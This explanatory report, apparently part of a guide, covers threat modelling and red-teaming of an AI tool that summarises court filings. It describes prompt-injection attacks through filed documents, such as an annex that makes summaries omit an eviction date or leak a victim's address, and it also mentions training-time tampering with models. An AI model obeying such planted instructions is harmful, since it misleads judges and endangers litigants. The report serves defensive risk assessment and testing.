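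A tree works back from the harm, whereas the diagram works forward from the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm, because teams that do so are more likely to find problems that matter in practice. However, a tree can contain only goals that somebody has already thought of. Going through the diagram can suggest new ones, so it makes sense to use both.

### Recording a route

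A list like the one above is too brief for the people who have to test and repair the system. In the scheme that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, Microsoft's AI red team records the system, the actor, the tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. Where it can, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from ATLAS or from MITRE's older database of conventional attacks, so that others can compare findings. In the paper's example, which resembles the court tool, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, an assistant that summarises the inbox follows it, and the user receives a malicious link.

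Route 5 would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The summary tool, including the case database and the clerk's screen |
| Actor | A landlord's lawyer, who can file documents in the case but does not know which model the court uses |
| Technique | LLM prompt injection (ATLAS technique AML.T0051), through a stored document |
| Procedure | The lawyer files an annex containing an instruction. The tenant files a request. The tool retrieves the annex while summarising the request. |
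| Weakness | The tool puts both parties' documents into one prompt, and the model cannot reliably tell them from the court's instruction |
| Impact | The summary omits the eviction date, the clerk chooses "ordinary", and the judge sees the request after the tenant has lost the flat |

In a real record, the procedure would include the exact wording so that engineers could repeat the attack after a repair, and the court would have to keep it confidential. Filling in the impact also shows that the attack may fail, because the classifier works from the tenant's own filing, not the summary, and may still suggest "urgent". The clerk would then see an urgent label beside a summary that mentions no deadline. The attack succeeds only if the clerk trusts the summary and changes the label, so a warning about such mismatches might be a simple way to stop it.

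Microsoft's team also uses the scheme to record failures that ordinary users cause by accident, so the court could use the same form for a lawyer who negligently cites invented precedents.

### How many routes a team misses

Experiments suggest that one team working for an afternoon finds only a handful of threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, gave 45 master's students the plans of a home monitoring system. The students worked in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. Some teams applied STRIDE to each part of the diagram and the others to each interaction between parts. The researchers compared the answers with their own list and calculated precision, the share of a team's threats that were correct:

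precision = correct threats / (correct threats + incorrect threats)

Teams that examined the system part by part found 5.3 correct threats on average, with a precision of 0.40. Teams that examined it interaction by interaction found 5.9, with a precision of 0.43. These differences were not statistically significant. Individual teams differed much more. Two teams found ten correct threats each, two found none, and another team listed 70 threats, of which seven were correct.

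The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams, who spent longer on the task. They averaged 14.3 correct threats when working part by part and 11.6 when working by interaction, again with no significant difference. The two studies suggest that the number of people and the hours they spend matter more than the variant of the method, though neither set out to test team size. Both used students, and most of those in the replication were new to threat modelling. The replication didn't count the threats that teams missed, so it cannot show what share of the full list they found. Its teams did worst on repudiation and elevation of privilege. The latter is a concern for the court, because it is the most natural category for a litigant's text that gains the force of a court instruction.

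There is little evidence for other methods. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises an experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how someone might abuse a system, but that difference wasn't significant either. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) notes that Microsoft had published no evidence that the part-by-part version of STRIDE works. A court would probably gain more from having two groups work separately and then combining their lists than from deliberating over which method to use. Schneier similarly advises passing a finished tree to somebody else to extend, over several months if necessary, and concedes that there is always a chance of missing an attack.

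Language models can help extend the list, but someone has to check the results. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested 52 configurations of eight models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to rely on. Errors matter less when proposing routes than when sorting them, since a bad suggestion takes only a minute or so of a reviewer's time.

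Catalogues also have gaps. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terms as a starting point, not an exhaustive list, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, compared 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The best, OWASP's guidance on agents, scored 65.3% for coverage, and five threats appeared in none of the frameworks. The percentages are rough because generative AI drafted the list of threats before an expert reviewed it. The gaps are probably larger for courts than for most organisations, because few attacks on courts have been documented.

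The diagram can be wrong as well. Microsoft warns that parts missing from it may leave vulnerabilities in the finished system, and in a court the missing parts are often staff habits. Clerks may share a login at the front desk, or paste filings into a chatbot that the court never approved, as in route 12. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and some of that use probably didn't follow the official diagram. Staff who break a rule have good reason not to mention it in a workshop with their manager. An anonymous questionnaire, or a check of which websites the court's computers connect to, is more likely to reveal what they do.

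## Ranking attack routes by cost and impact

The imaginary court has twelve attack routes on its list and cannot deal with all of them at once. To decide where to start, defenders estimate what an attacker needs to carry out each attack (its cost) and how much harm it does if it succeeds (its impact). Low-cost attacks that do severe harm generally come first. These estimates are hard to make because few courts have any past attacks to count.

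### What an attack costs the attacker

One established method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators who follow its manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), calculate an attack's "attack potential" by giving it points for five factors. The table shows the scale for each factor and gives illustrative points for three of the court's routes.

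| Factor | Scale | A landlord's annex contains an instruction | A lawyer pads a request with urgent-sounding words | Somebody tampers with the model during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (experts in several fields) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
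| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several bespoke kinds) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 2 | 11 | 46 |

A total of up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above that Beyond High. The annex scores 2 because a lawyer can write and test the instruction in a few days and file it like any other document. Padding takes longer because the lawyer has to watch how quickly the court handles dozens of filings to learn which words matter.

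The factors can partly replace one another. An attacker without expertise can spend more time on trial and error, or download a tool that an expert wrote. Evaluators score the route by the easier combination. They treat a route as closed, whatever its scores on the other factors, if the attacker could never get enough access, for example because a secret changes every week and the attack takes two weeks.

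Common Criteria calls the point values "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. The points count the chance of discovery under opportunity but leave out the punishment that could follow, so a lawyer who could be struck off scores the same as a litigant who faces no such penalty. A court therefore has to consider punishment separately.

### Finding the cheapest branch

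Costs in money can go straight into an attack tree. Schneier gives the rule:

cost of an OR node = cost of its cheapest child

cost of an AND node = sum of the costs of its children

The violent husband who wants his wife's address had four branches in the tree above. With invented costs, they look like this:

| Branch | What he has to pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A. He reads it in a summary | Writing an instruction into a filing ($100) | $100 |
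| B. An insider tells him | Bribing a court employee ($5,000) or a supplier's employee ($8,000) | $5,000 |
| C. He uses her lawyer's account | Stealing the password ($550) and finding the document ($50) | $600 |
| D. He phones, posing as her lawyer | Looking up the lawyer and the case number ($40) and making the call ($10) | $50 |

The branches are alternatives, so he can choose the cheapest and reach the goal for $50. If the court buys a filter that raises the cost of branch A to $2,000, the goal still costs $50, because he can phone. If the court instead tells clerks to call lawyers back on a registered number, the cost of branch D might rise to $1,000, and branch A becomes the cheapest at $100. If the court also stops the tool from retrieving confidential documents for these summaries, branch A closes and the goal costs $600.

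In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe rises to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because a thief can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

An attack tree also has to account for who the attacker is. The husband may not have $5,000, so branch B hardly matters for him, but a foreign state looking for a dissident could easily afford it. Schneier notes that bored graduate students rarely resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals may accept the risk of prison.

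The rule works for money and hours, which add up across joint steps, but not for skill. If one step needs a layman and the next an expert, the attack needs an expert, so Common Criteria takes the highest level of expertise. It has a separate rating for attacks that need experts in different fields. The rule also ignores the chance of success. The husband could read his summaries and wait for the model to copy the address by mistake, which costs nothing but may never happen. Schneier therefore suggests adding probabilities to the tree.

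### How bad a successful attack would be

Attacks on the court differ in severity, meaning how badly a successful attack hurts each person. A tenant who loses a flat is much worse off than one whose fee refund arrives late. Attacks differ even more in how many people they affect. An instruction in one annex harms one household, but a tampered model could harm everyone whose opponent knows the trigger.

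Some harms are reversible. A judge can rehear a request after a misleading summary, and an agency can pay a missed benefit later, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential address. Reversibility depends partly on detection, because a mistake that the court could have corrected becomes permanent if nobody notices it before the appeal deadline. Attacks that leave no trace can also continue for years.

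If a court ranked attack routes by converting all this into money, as a company usually would, it would protect its richest litigants first. The method has some basis, since courts do something similar when they award damages, but damages often follow the victim's income or the value of the claim. A cleaner's unpaid wages would therefore count for less than a small error in a commercial lease.

Measuring harm in money also allows many small harms to outweigh a grave one. If the court valued a day's delay at $10 and the exposure of an address at $50,000, then making 5,001 people wait one extra day would count as worse than revealing one woman's address to her violent husband. Most people would reject that, because each person has a right to safety and a fair hearing, and shorter waits for others do not compensate someone for losing it.

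A court that refuses to compare harms still has to choose which attack routes its engineers work on, because their time is limited. A reasonable compromise is to count the people who suffer serious, irreversible harm, and to list delays and other lesser harms separately. Someone has to decide what counts as serious, but at least others can see and dispute that decision.

### Two scoring systems

Software engineers usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what access and user help the attack needs, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), critics said that version 3.1 did not adequately represent health and human safety. Version 4.0 added supplemental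 measures of safety, how well a system recovers, and whether attackers can automate the attack.

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The score describes how severe a flaw is, so a flaw that removes dates from the court's summaries gets the same base score whether the missing date concerns an eviction or a refund.

OWASP, which publishes the list of top risks for language models, has built a second system on top of CVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The system covers AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools. OWASP argues that these abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous, so the formula adds an "uplift" to the CVSS score:

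uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors scores 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, access to tools, memory, unpredictability, opacity and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

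Suppose that the instruction in the landlord's annex has a CVSS score of 5.0. The court's tool gets 1 for memory, because it retrieves documents weeks after somebody filed them. It gets 0.5 each for its use of natural language, its use of context, unpredictability and opacity, and 0 for the rest, including autonomy, since a clerk confirms every label. The factors add up to 3.0:

uplift = 5.0 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 1.455

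AIVSS = (5.0 + 1.455) × 1 = 6.5 after rounding

If the court dismisses the clerk and lets the tool label filings by itself, autonomy rises to 1 and, assuming the CVSS score stays the same, the result is 6.9. Both scores fall in the "medium" band (4.0 to 6.9), and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. The rating therefore treats the two setups as equivalent, even though the second removes the only person who checks the tool's work.

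When most of an AIVSS score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting what the AI system can do instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This advice suits courts well because prompt injection has no complete fix, so restricting the tool is often the only reliable option. CVSS remains useful for ordinary flaws in the portal, such as weak logins, and AIVSS for comparing agents, but the court can't use either to decide whether to deal first with the husband or the landlord.

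### Ranking five routes

To compare those two, the court can estimate how many people each route would irreversibly harm in a year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × people harmed per success

Attack cost affects the first number, because cheap routes attract more attempts. Every figure in the table is illustrative.

| Route | Attack potential | Attempts per year | Chance of success | People harmed per success | Expected harm |
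|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a landlord's annex hides the eviction date | 2 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 1.0 |
| The husband gets the address from a summary | 2 | 5 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A very poor scan hides a damaging letter | 1 | 200 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| A lawyer pads a routine request with urgent-sounding words | 11 | 500 | 20% | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Somebody tampered with the model during training | 46 | 0.001 | 50% | 300 | 0.15 |

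The 0.02 for poor scans means that only one successful attack in 50 causes permanent harm, because the other side usually points out the missing letter. Padding mostly causes delays, though one case in 500 here ends with somebody else losing a home.

The 5% for the annex covers the whole route, including a clerk who fails to notice. The model alone may be much easier to fool. *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais*, an article by a Brazilian lawyer (Alcântara, 2026), reports that a review of 128 studies found success rates above 90% against unprotected systems.

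The tampered model ranks last because the court assumes that tampering happens once in a thousand years. If it happened once in a hundred years, the expected harm would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.5, and the route would rank first. No court has the evidence to tell these two rates apart. The annex route's rank is more secure, because it stays above the husband, scans and padding routes unless its estimate falls by half or one of theirs at least doubles.

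The court should not necessarily make repairs in the order of the risks. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, states the usual rule that a defence is worth buying if it costs less than the risk it removes. The court can apply this rule using working days instead of money. If engineers need two days to stop the tool from retrieving confidential documents, they prevent 0.25 expected victims per day of work. If separating the parties' documents takes 20 days and halves the risk from annexes, they prevent 0.025 per day. The court should do the two-day job first, although the route it blocks, the husband's, is second on the list of risks.

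### When an attack pays

The number of attempts depends on whether attackers expect to benefit. For someone who wants money, an attack pays when

added chance of success × gain > chance of detection × penalty + cost

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, imposed a joint fine of 10% of the value of the claim over a hidden instruction, as Alcântara reports. Take a fine of that size, a 50% chance of detection, and an attack that costs nothing. If V is the value of the claim and the attacker hopes to win all of it, the attack pays when

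added chance × V > 0.5 × 0.1V

added chance > 0.05

A claimant with a 40% chance of winning therefore benefits from any trick that raises that chance above 45%. Even if detection were certain, the claimant would still benefit from a trick that added more than ten percentage points.

This assumes that attackers keep what they win even after the court detects them. Buldas and colleagues make the same simplification in a fuller model, where the penalty can differ depending on whether the attack succeeded. In their example, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $150,000. The average penalty is $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, so the attacker can expect to lose $100:

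−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −100

The simplification suits a theft better than a lawsuit. A judge who finds a hidden instruction before ruling can ignore the tainted summary, so the attacker gains nothing from it. If d is the chance of detection, the attack then pays only when

(1 − d) × added chance × V > d × 0.1V

The table shows how many percentage points an attack has to add before it pays, with the fine still at 10% of the claim.

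| Chance of detection | Attacker keeps the gain | Attacker loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 8 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |

Early detection greatly strengthens deterrence. A court that detects half of all attacks before ruling would have to raise the fine to 90% of the claim to match the deterrent effect of detecting nine in ten. Detecting an attack after the case ends deters much less, unless the court can reopen its decision.

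The calculation leaves out professional discipline, which may matter more to a lawyer than the fine. For a $20,000 claim, the fine is $2,000. If detection also brings a 2% chance of losing a career worth $500,000, the expected penalty on detection rises by $10,000. Under the original assumptions, the attack would then have to raise the chance of winning by 30 percentage points to break even, up from five. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings also gains only that share, yet may have to pay the whole of a joint fine. Neither consideration applies to a litigant without a lawyer.

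Criminal prosecution, damage to reputation and the attacker's own conscience are also missing, as is delay, which some defendants value nearly as much as winning. Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks detection is, so a scanner that nobody outside the court knows about catches attacks without deterring them. The husband doesn't want money. Buldas and colleagues say that non-financial motives can usually be given a monetary value, but concede that terrorism fits their model badly, and his case seems to fit no better.

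### Objections to rankings of this kind

Many organisations use a simpler method, the risk matrix. They rate likelihood and severity from, say, 1 to 3, multiply the two ratings and deal with the highest scores first. The ratings are ordinal, so a 3 is more than a 1 but not necessarily three times as much, and multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a risk matrix multiplies a likelihood rating by a harm rating. A likelihood of 1% to 10% a year rates 2, anything higher rates 3, and harm to 10 to 100 people rates 2. A route with an 11% chance of harming 11 people scores 3 × 2 = 6, and one with a 9% chance of harming 99 people scores 2 × 2 = 4. The matrix ranks the first route higher, but its expected harm is 1.2 people a year and the second's is 8.9.

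*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe. The court's list fits this pattern, since scans are common but mostly harmless, while a tampered model is rare but far-reaching.

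People who use matrices defend them on practical grounds. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says they keep a workshop focused and encourage discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. His argument supports using a matrix to start a discussion, but not using the products of its ratings to divide a budget.

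*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends numerical ranges and probability distributions instead of ordinal ratings. These also rest on guesses, but a range such as "between once in a hundred and once in ten thousand years" shows how little the court knows about tampered models, which the word "rare" would hide. The objection to ordinal scales also applies to the scoring systems above. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, but its own formula adds and multiplies ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1.

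Raters also disagree. Cox points out that severity can't be categorised objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. A court can reduce this disagreement by asking raters to write down their estimates and reasons separately before they meet. They then need to discuss only the differences that would change the ranking.

Some disagreements are informative. If an engineer thinks clerks catch 95% of bad summaries and a clerk says 50%, the clerk probably knows something about busy mornings that the engineer doesn't. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting specialists in the harm concerned, such as psychologists for psychological harm. For the husband's route, the specialist could be someone who works with victims of domestic violence.

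Blocking one route can help even when attackers switch to another, as the husband's tree shows. Each of the two effective measures made his cheapest remaining branch more expensive, and an attacker who cannot steal a password may have to give up. The court should therefore judge a defence by how much it raises the cost of reaching the goal by the cheapest remaining route, and recalculate the tree after every repair.

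The last objection is that AI makes skilled attacks cheap, so cost estimates soon go out of date. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI makes it easier to attack software, and that real attackers already use it to assist with or automate parts of their work. In its 2026 scoring system, OWASP gives a demonstrated attack almost the same multiplier as one in active use, reasoning that AI can turn the description of a flaw into a working attack. Both are expert judgements, and neither includes a figure for how much an attacker saves.

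The Common Criteria factors help show which routes AI would change most. Suppose AI removes the need for expertise on both of the routes below. If it also cuts the time for padding a request from a month to a day, the score for padding falls from 11 to 4, which moves it from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. If it cuts the time for tampering with the model from over six months to one month, that score falls from 46 to 25, but stays Beyond High because the attacker still needs inside knowledge and access to the training process.

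Alcântara expects the simplest ways of hiding text to be the most common, since they need no advanced technical knowledge, and more elaborate ones to be rarer, since they require a deep understanding of file formats or of the model. AI is likely to matter most for the elaborate methods, because the simplest can hardly get any easier. A court should date its estimates for the elaborate methods and review those estimates first when better models come out.

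## How a red-team exercise is run

The court ranked the attack routes using guesses, such as a 5% chance that an instruction in a landlord's annex will hide an eviction date. A red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system as a real attacker would to find its weaknesses, can replace some of these guesses with test results. For the annex, testers would play the landlord's lawyer, file documents containing such an instruction in a copy of the court's system, and check whether the date disappears from the summary and whether a clerk notices.

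### How it differs from other tests

People who work on AI use the term for many different techniques, as IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* complained in 2024. Four other kinds of test are easy to confuse with a red-team exercise:

- A penetration test looks for ways to break into a particular network or program. The tester might find that the court's portal accepts weak passwords, and report that. A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as learning the wife's address, and might combine a stolen password with a phone call to a clerk.
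- A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of inputs and calculates a score. It is useful for comparing two models, but the inputs stay the same when the model resists them, whereas an attacker would try something else.
- An audit compares a system, and the people who run it, with a written standard. An auditor might check that a clerk really does confirm every label.
- A bias evaluation, like the bias audit described earlier, doesn't involve an attacker.

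The type of test can change how risky an AI application appears. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to a pilot run by NIST. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users, and scored them for unreliable answers on a scale up to 10, where a higher score means more risk. One travel planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 with red-teamers, according to NIST (2025). A meal planner scored higher with fixed prompts (6.30) than with red-teamers (3.39). The scoring method is new and the sample is tiny, so these figures don't establish a pattern.

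### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) had teams that attacked classified computer systems to find their weaknesses.

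A 1997 exercise did a lot to convince the American military that it needed red teams. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes how an NSA team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. The team showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure, and got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously disrupt military command. Its chief targeting officer said the defenders were "on the run by the third day", and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have.

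The department set up its first joint command for defending networks in December 1998, and this eventually became US Cyber Command. Before then, only months after the exercise, real intruders had entered military networks in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. According to a briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the incident "confirmed" what the exercise had found, legal issues remained unresolved, and there was still no effective warning system. The declassified slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list further red-teaming among the next steps, along with checks that the solutions worked.

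Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked language models from eight developers at the hacker conference DEF CON, by the organisers' count in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. That October, President Biden told NIST to develop standards for "extensive red-team testing", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

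### The stages of an exercise

Before an exercise starts, the host organisation and the testers agree written rules of engagement, a practice that Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to copy from conventional security testing. The rules set out the scope, the attackers to imitate, the actions that are off limits, and who reports a flaw to whom. They also record the testers' permission, which protects them legally, since an honest test can look much like a crime. The imaginary court can't grant all the permission needed itself, because its language model runs on a supplier's computers and the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith research. The court should get the supplier's consent in the contract.

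The testers then choose an attacker from the threat model and work within that attacker's limits. The landlord's lawyer can file documents and read summaries but has never seen the court's standing instruction to the model. Testers who have read it may find attacks that the lawyer would not. But a patient lawyer could work out much of the instruction in a year, and a test lasts perhaps two weeks. A reasonable approach is to test without inside knowledge in the first week and with it in the second, and to report the two sets of results separately.

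The rules also need to protect live cases and personal data. For the court, they might forbid filing through the real portal, using a real litigant's address, or trying to overload the system. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), on an exercise run by Singapore's government, mentions a similar ban on overloading and on brute force (trying huge numbers of possibilities). If testers find a flaw that is currently exposing real people's data, they should stop and tell the court immediately.

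Automated attackers need tighter limits than human ones. The Spectator's *America's lead over China in the AI race is fragile* reported in August 2026 that AI systems undergoing hacking tests had broken into real companies twice in two weeks. If the court's testers use an AI agent to generate attacks, they should run it on computers with no connection to the live portal or anyone else's network.

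Automation is still worth having because software can try a thousand variations of an attack overnight, though people are better at inventing attacks and at deciding whether a strange summary would mislead a judge. Conventional security teams use automated tools to eliminate the easy flaws first, because attackers start there too. Sinha and colleagues complain that the equivalent tools for AI are mostly unmaintained research code that doesn't account for the software around the model.

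Repetition matters because a language model can respond differently to the same input. In Singapore, identical prompts sometimes leaked data and sometimes didn't. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who tries an attack only once will probably miss it if it works 5% of the time. The chance of seeing it succeed at least once rises to 64% with 20 attempts and 95% with 60. The winner of one DEF CON contest found that judges wanted hundreds of samples as evidence of a broad flaw in a model, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

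Testers therefore have to record failed attacks as well as successful ones. NIST asked its red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether the tester had changed strategy. It also asked whether it was obvious when an attack had succeeded. In 111 of their 964 initial judgements of conversations from the pilot, NIST's reviewers could not tell whether the application had broken its rules. Singapore's organisers avoided this problem by planting a secret phrase in each application and counting an attack as successful only if the tester obtained the phrase. The court could plant a made-up address in a confidential document and search the summaries for it.

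Repairs come next. The testers demonstrate the flaw and argue how serious it is, and the host decides what to change. A few lines of code often fix a flaw in ordinary software, but many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise treating each one as a whole class of attacks and adding layers of defence around the model. If the testers get an instruction past the court's model, for example, blocking that exact wording would do very little.

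Finally, the testers repeat the original attack and try versions adapted to the repair. They should also rerun ordinary filings, because a new filter might reject one from a tenant who innocently quotes a landlord's instructions. Majumdar and colleagues say red-teaming becomes a performance without this loop of tracking, fixing and checking.

### Testing without affecting a real person

The safest material is synthetic, meaning that the testers make it up. They can write a complete housing case, with an invented landlord and tenant, an annex and an eviction date. The NIST pilot went further and replaced sensitive subjects altogether. Its testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private information, so a successful attack harmed nobody. But synthetic files tend to be too neat. Real filings include crooked scans, handwritten notes and 200-page annexes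 in the wrong order, and a model may behave differently on them.

To process these files, the court needs a shadow copy, which is a second installation with the same model, instructions and settings but no way to send anything to a judge or a party. The copy must also be cut off from the retraining process, or the test filings could end up in the classifier's training data three months later and poison it. The copy goes out of date whenever the supplier updates the model, so the testers should record which version they tested.

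Closed cases are more realistic, and they allow a direct comparison. Suppose that testers take 100 old eviction requests and run them through the shadow copy, and three summaries omit the eviction date. They then add an annex with a hidden instruction to each case and run all 100 again. This time 23 summaries omit the date. The attack accounts for about 20 of these, since the tool would have got roughly three wrong anyway. (The figures are invented.)

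People in a closed case can still need protection. A woman who left her husband, for example, may need her address kept secret long after the judge has ruled. Testers should replace names, addresses and dates consistently throughout the file, avoid cases that could still go to appeal, and make sure the supplier doesn't keep the text. It is better to leave out cases so unusual that a neighbour would recognise them even with every name changed.

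Police forces can use similar methods. To test face recognition, a force can add photographs of consenting volunteers to a watch list in a shadow copy of the system, then have them walk past a camera in disguise. Using a shadow copy prevents alerts from reaching officers, and holding the test in a closed yard avoids scanning passers-by. To test software that writes police reports, a force can have actors stage a traffic stop in front of a body camera.

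The clerk is the hardest part to test. If clerks know which filings contain attacks, they will look for them, but secretly testing staff would damage trust. The court can tell clerks that it will run an exercise on the shadow copy some time that month, and promise not to use the results in anyone's appraisal. Clerks will probably be a little more alert than usual, so the test will slightly overstate how safe the court is.

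### Whether to test the model or the whole system

Much AI red-teaming consists of people typing prompts into a model to make it produce something it should not. This is useful because thousands of organisations may use the same model, so a developer who finds a flaw can reduce it for all of them. A court can't change the model's weights, and it can't gather nearly as many attackers as the developer can. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from a US government centre that tests AI, describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through the material they were processing. Attackers hijacked all 13 models at least once, but succeeded much more often with some than with others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked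 on weaker ones too. This kind of comparison would be very useful to a court choosing a supplier, which could never produce it alone.

Some supporters of separate AI testing argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They fear that treating it as a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly, and they want separate centres for reporting AI flaws.

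Sinha and colleagues reject this because attackers exploit the weakest link. They point out that individually safe components can be dangerous in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls. In the husband's attack tree, keeping the address out of the prompt closed his route through the summaries, which even a perfect filter left open. Research that concentrates on the model tends to overlook such routes and fixes. Critics cited in the paper complain, for example, that researchers celebrate tricking a chatbot into giving out information that anyone could find with a web search.

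Majumdar and colleagues also object to when red-teaming happens. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly test products they have already built. The paper divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and recommends red-teaming at each. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the court needs AI summaries at all.

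Microsoft's experience mostly supports testing the whole system. Its AI red team began in 2018 by testing for conventional security flaws and attacks on classifiers, and has since tested more than 100 generative AI products. The team advises testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model can be harmless in a writing aid and dangerous with medical records. It found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically complex ones. One video-processing product was vulnerable because it used an outdated piece of ordinary software, which a test of the model would have missed. The team recommends automation to cover more ground but considers human judgement essential, especially for harms that depend on culture or emotion. It also concludes that the work is never finished, and that repeated rounds of attack and repair can only make attacks harder.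 These are one company's reflections on its own products, not a controlled comparison of methods, but they draw on an unusually large number of tests.

The 5% estimate for the annex shows what each approach contributes. Suppose the tool retrieves the annex half the time, the model then obeys the instruction 40% of the time, and the clerk overlooks the missing date in a quarter of those cases:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05

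A test of the model measures only how often it obeys, the 0.4. If the court switches to a model that obeys half as often, the risk falls to 2.5%. The court could get the same reduction with its existing model by making the tool retrieve the other side's annexes half as often, but only a test of the whole system would reveal that option. So a court should spend its limited time testing the system and rely on developers and government institutes to test the model. A court cannot test for some model-level threats, such as poisoning during training. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies attempt this on advanced models.

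### Who should be on the team

The court's team needs conventional security testers and AI specialists, like the workshop that lists the attack routes, but it also needs a lawyer. In *Fit for Deployment*, Effoduh, a law professor, recalls a 2023 exercise in which his colleagues were looking for violent or biased output. When the model confidently made false statements about a living person, he thought of defamation. Without a lawyer, he argues, the team might have labelled such answers "problematic outputs". In the court's exercise, a housing lawyer would know that a summary can ruin a tenant's case by leaving out that the notice arrived late, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

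The red team should include clerks because they know the unofficial shortcuts. But clerks are also possible attackers in the threat model, so a clerk who helps design the tests should not be the only person to see the results.

People the system affects notice things that these professionals would all miss. Engineers testing the husband's route will search the summaries for the wife's address, but someone who has fled a violent partner might point out that the name of a child's school, or the town where she sees a doctor, is enough to find her.

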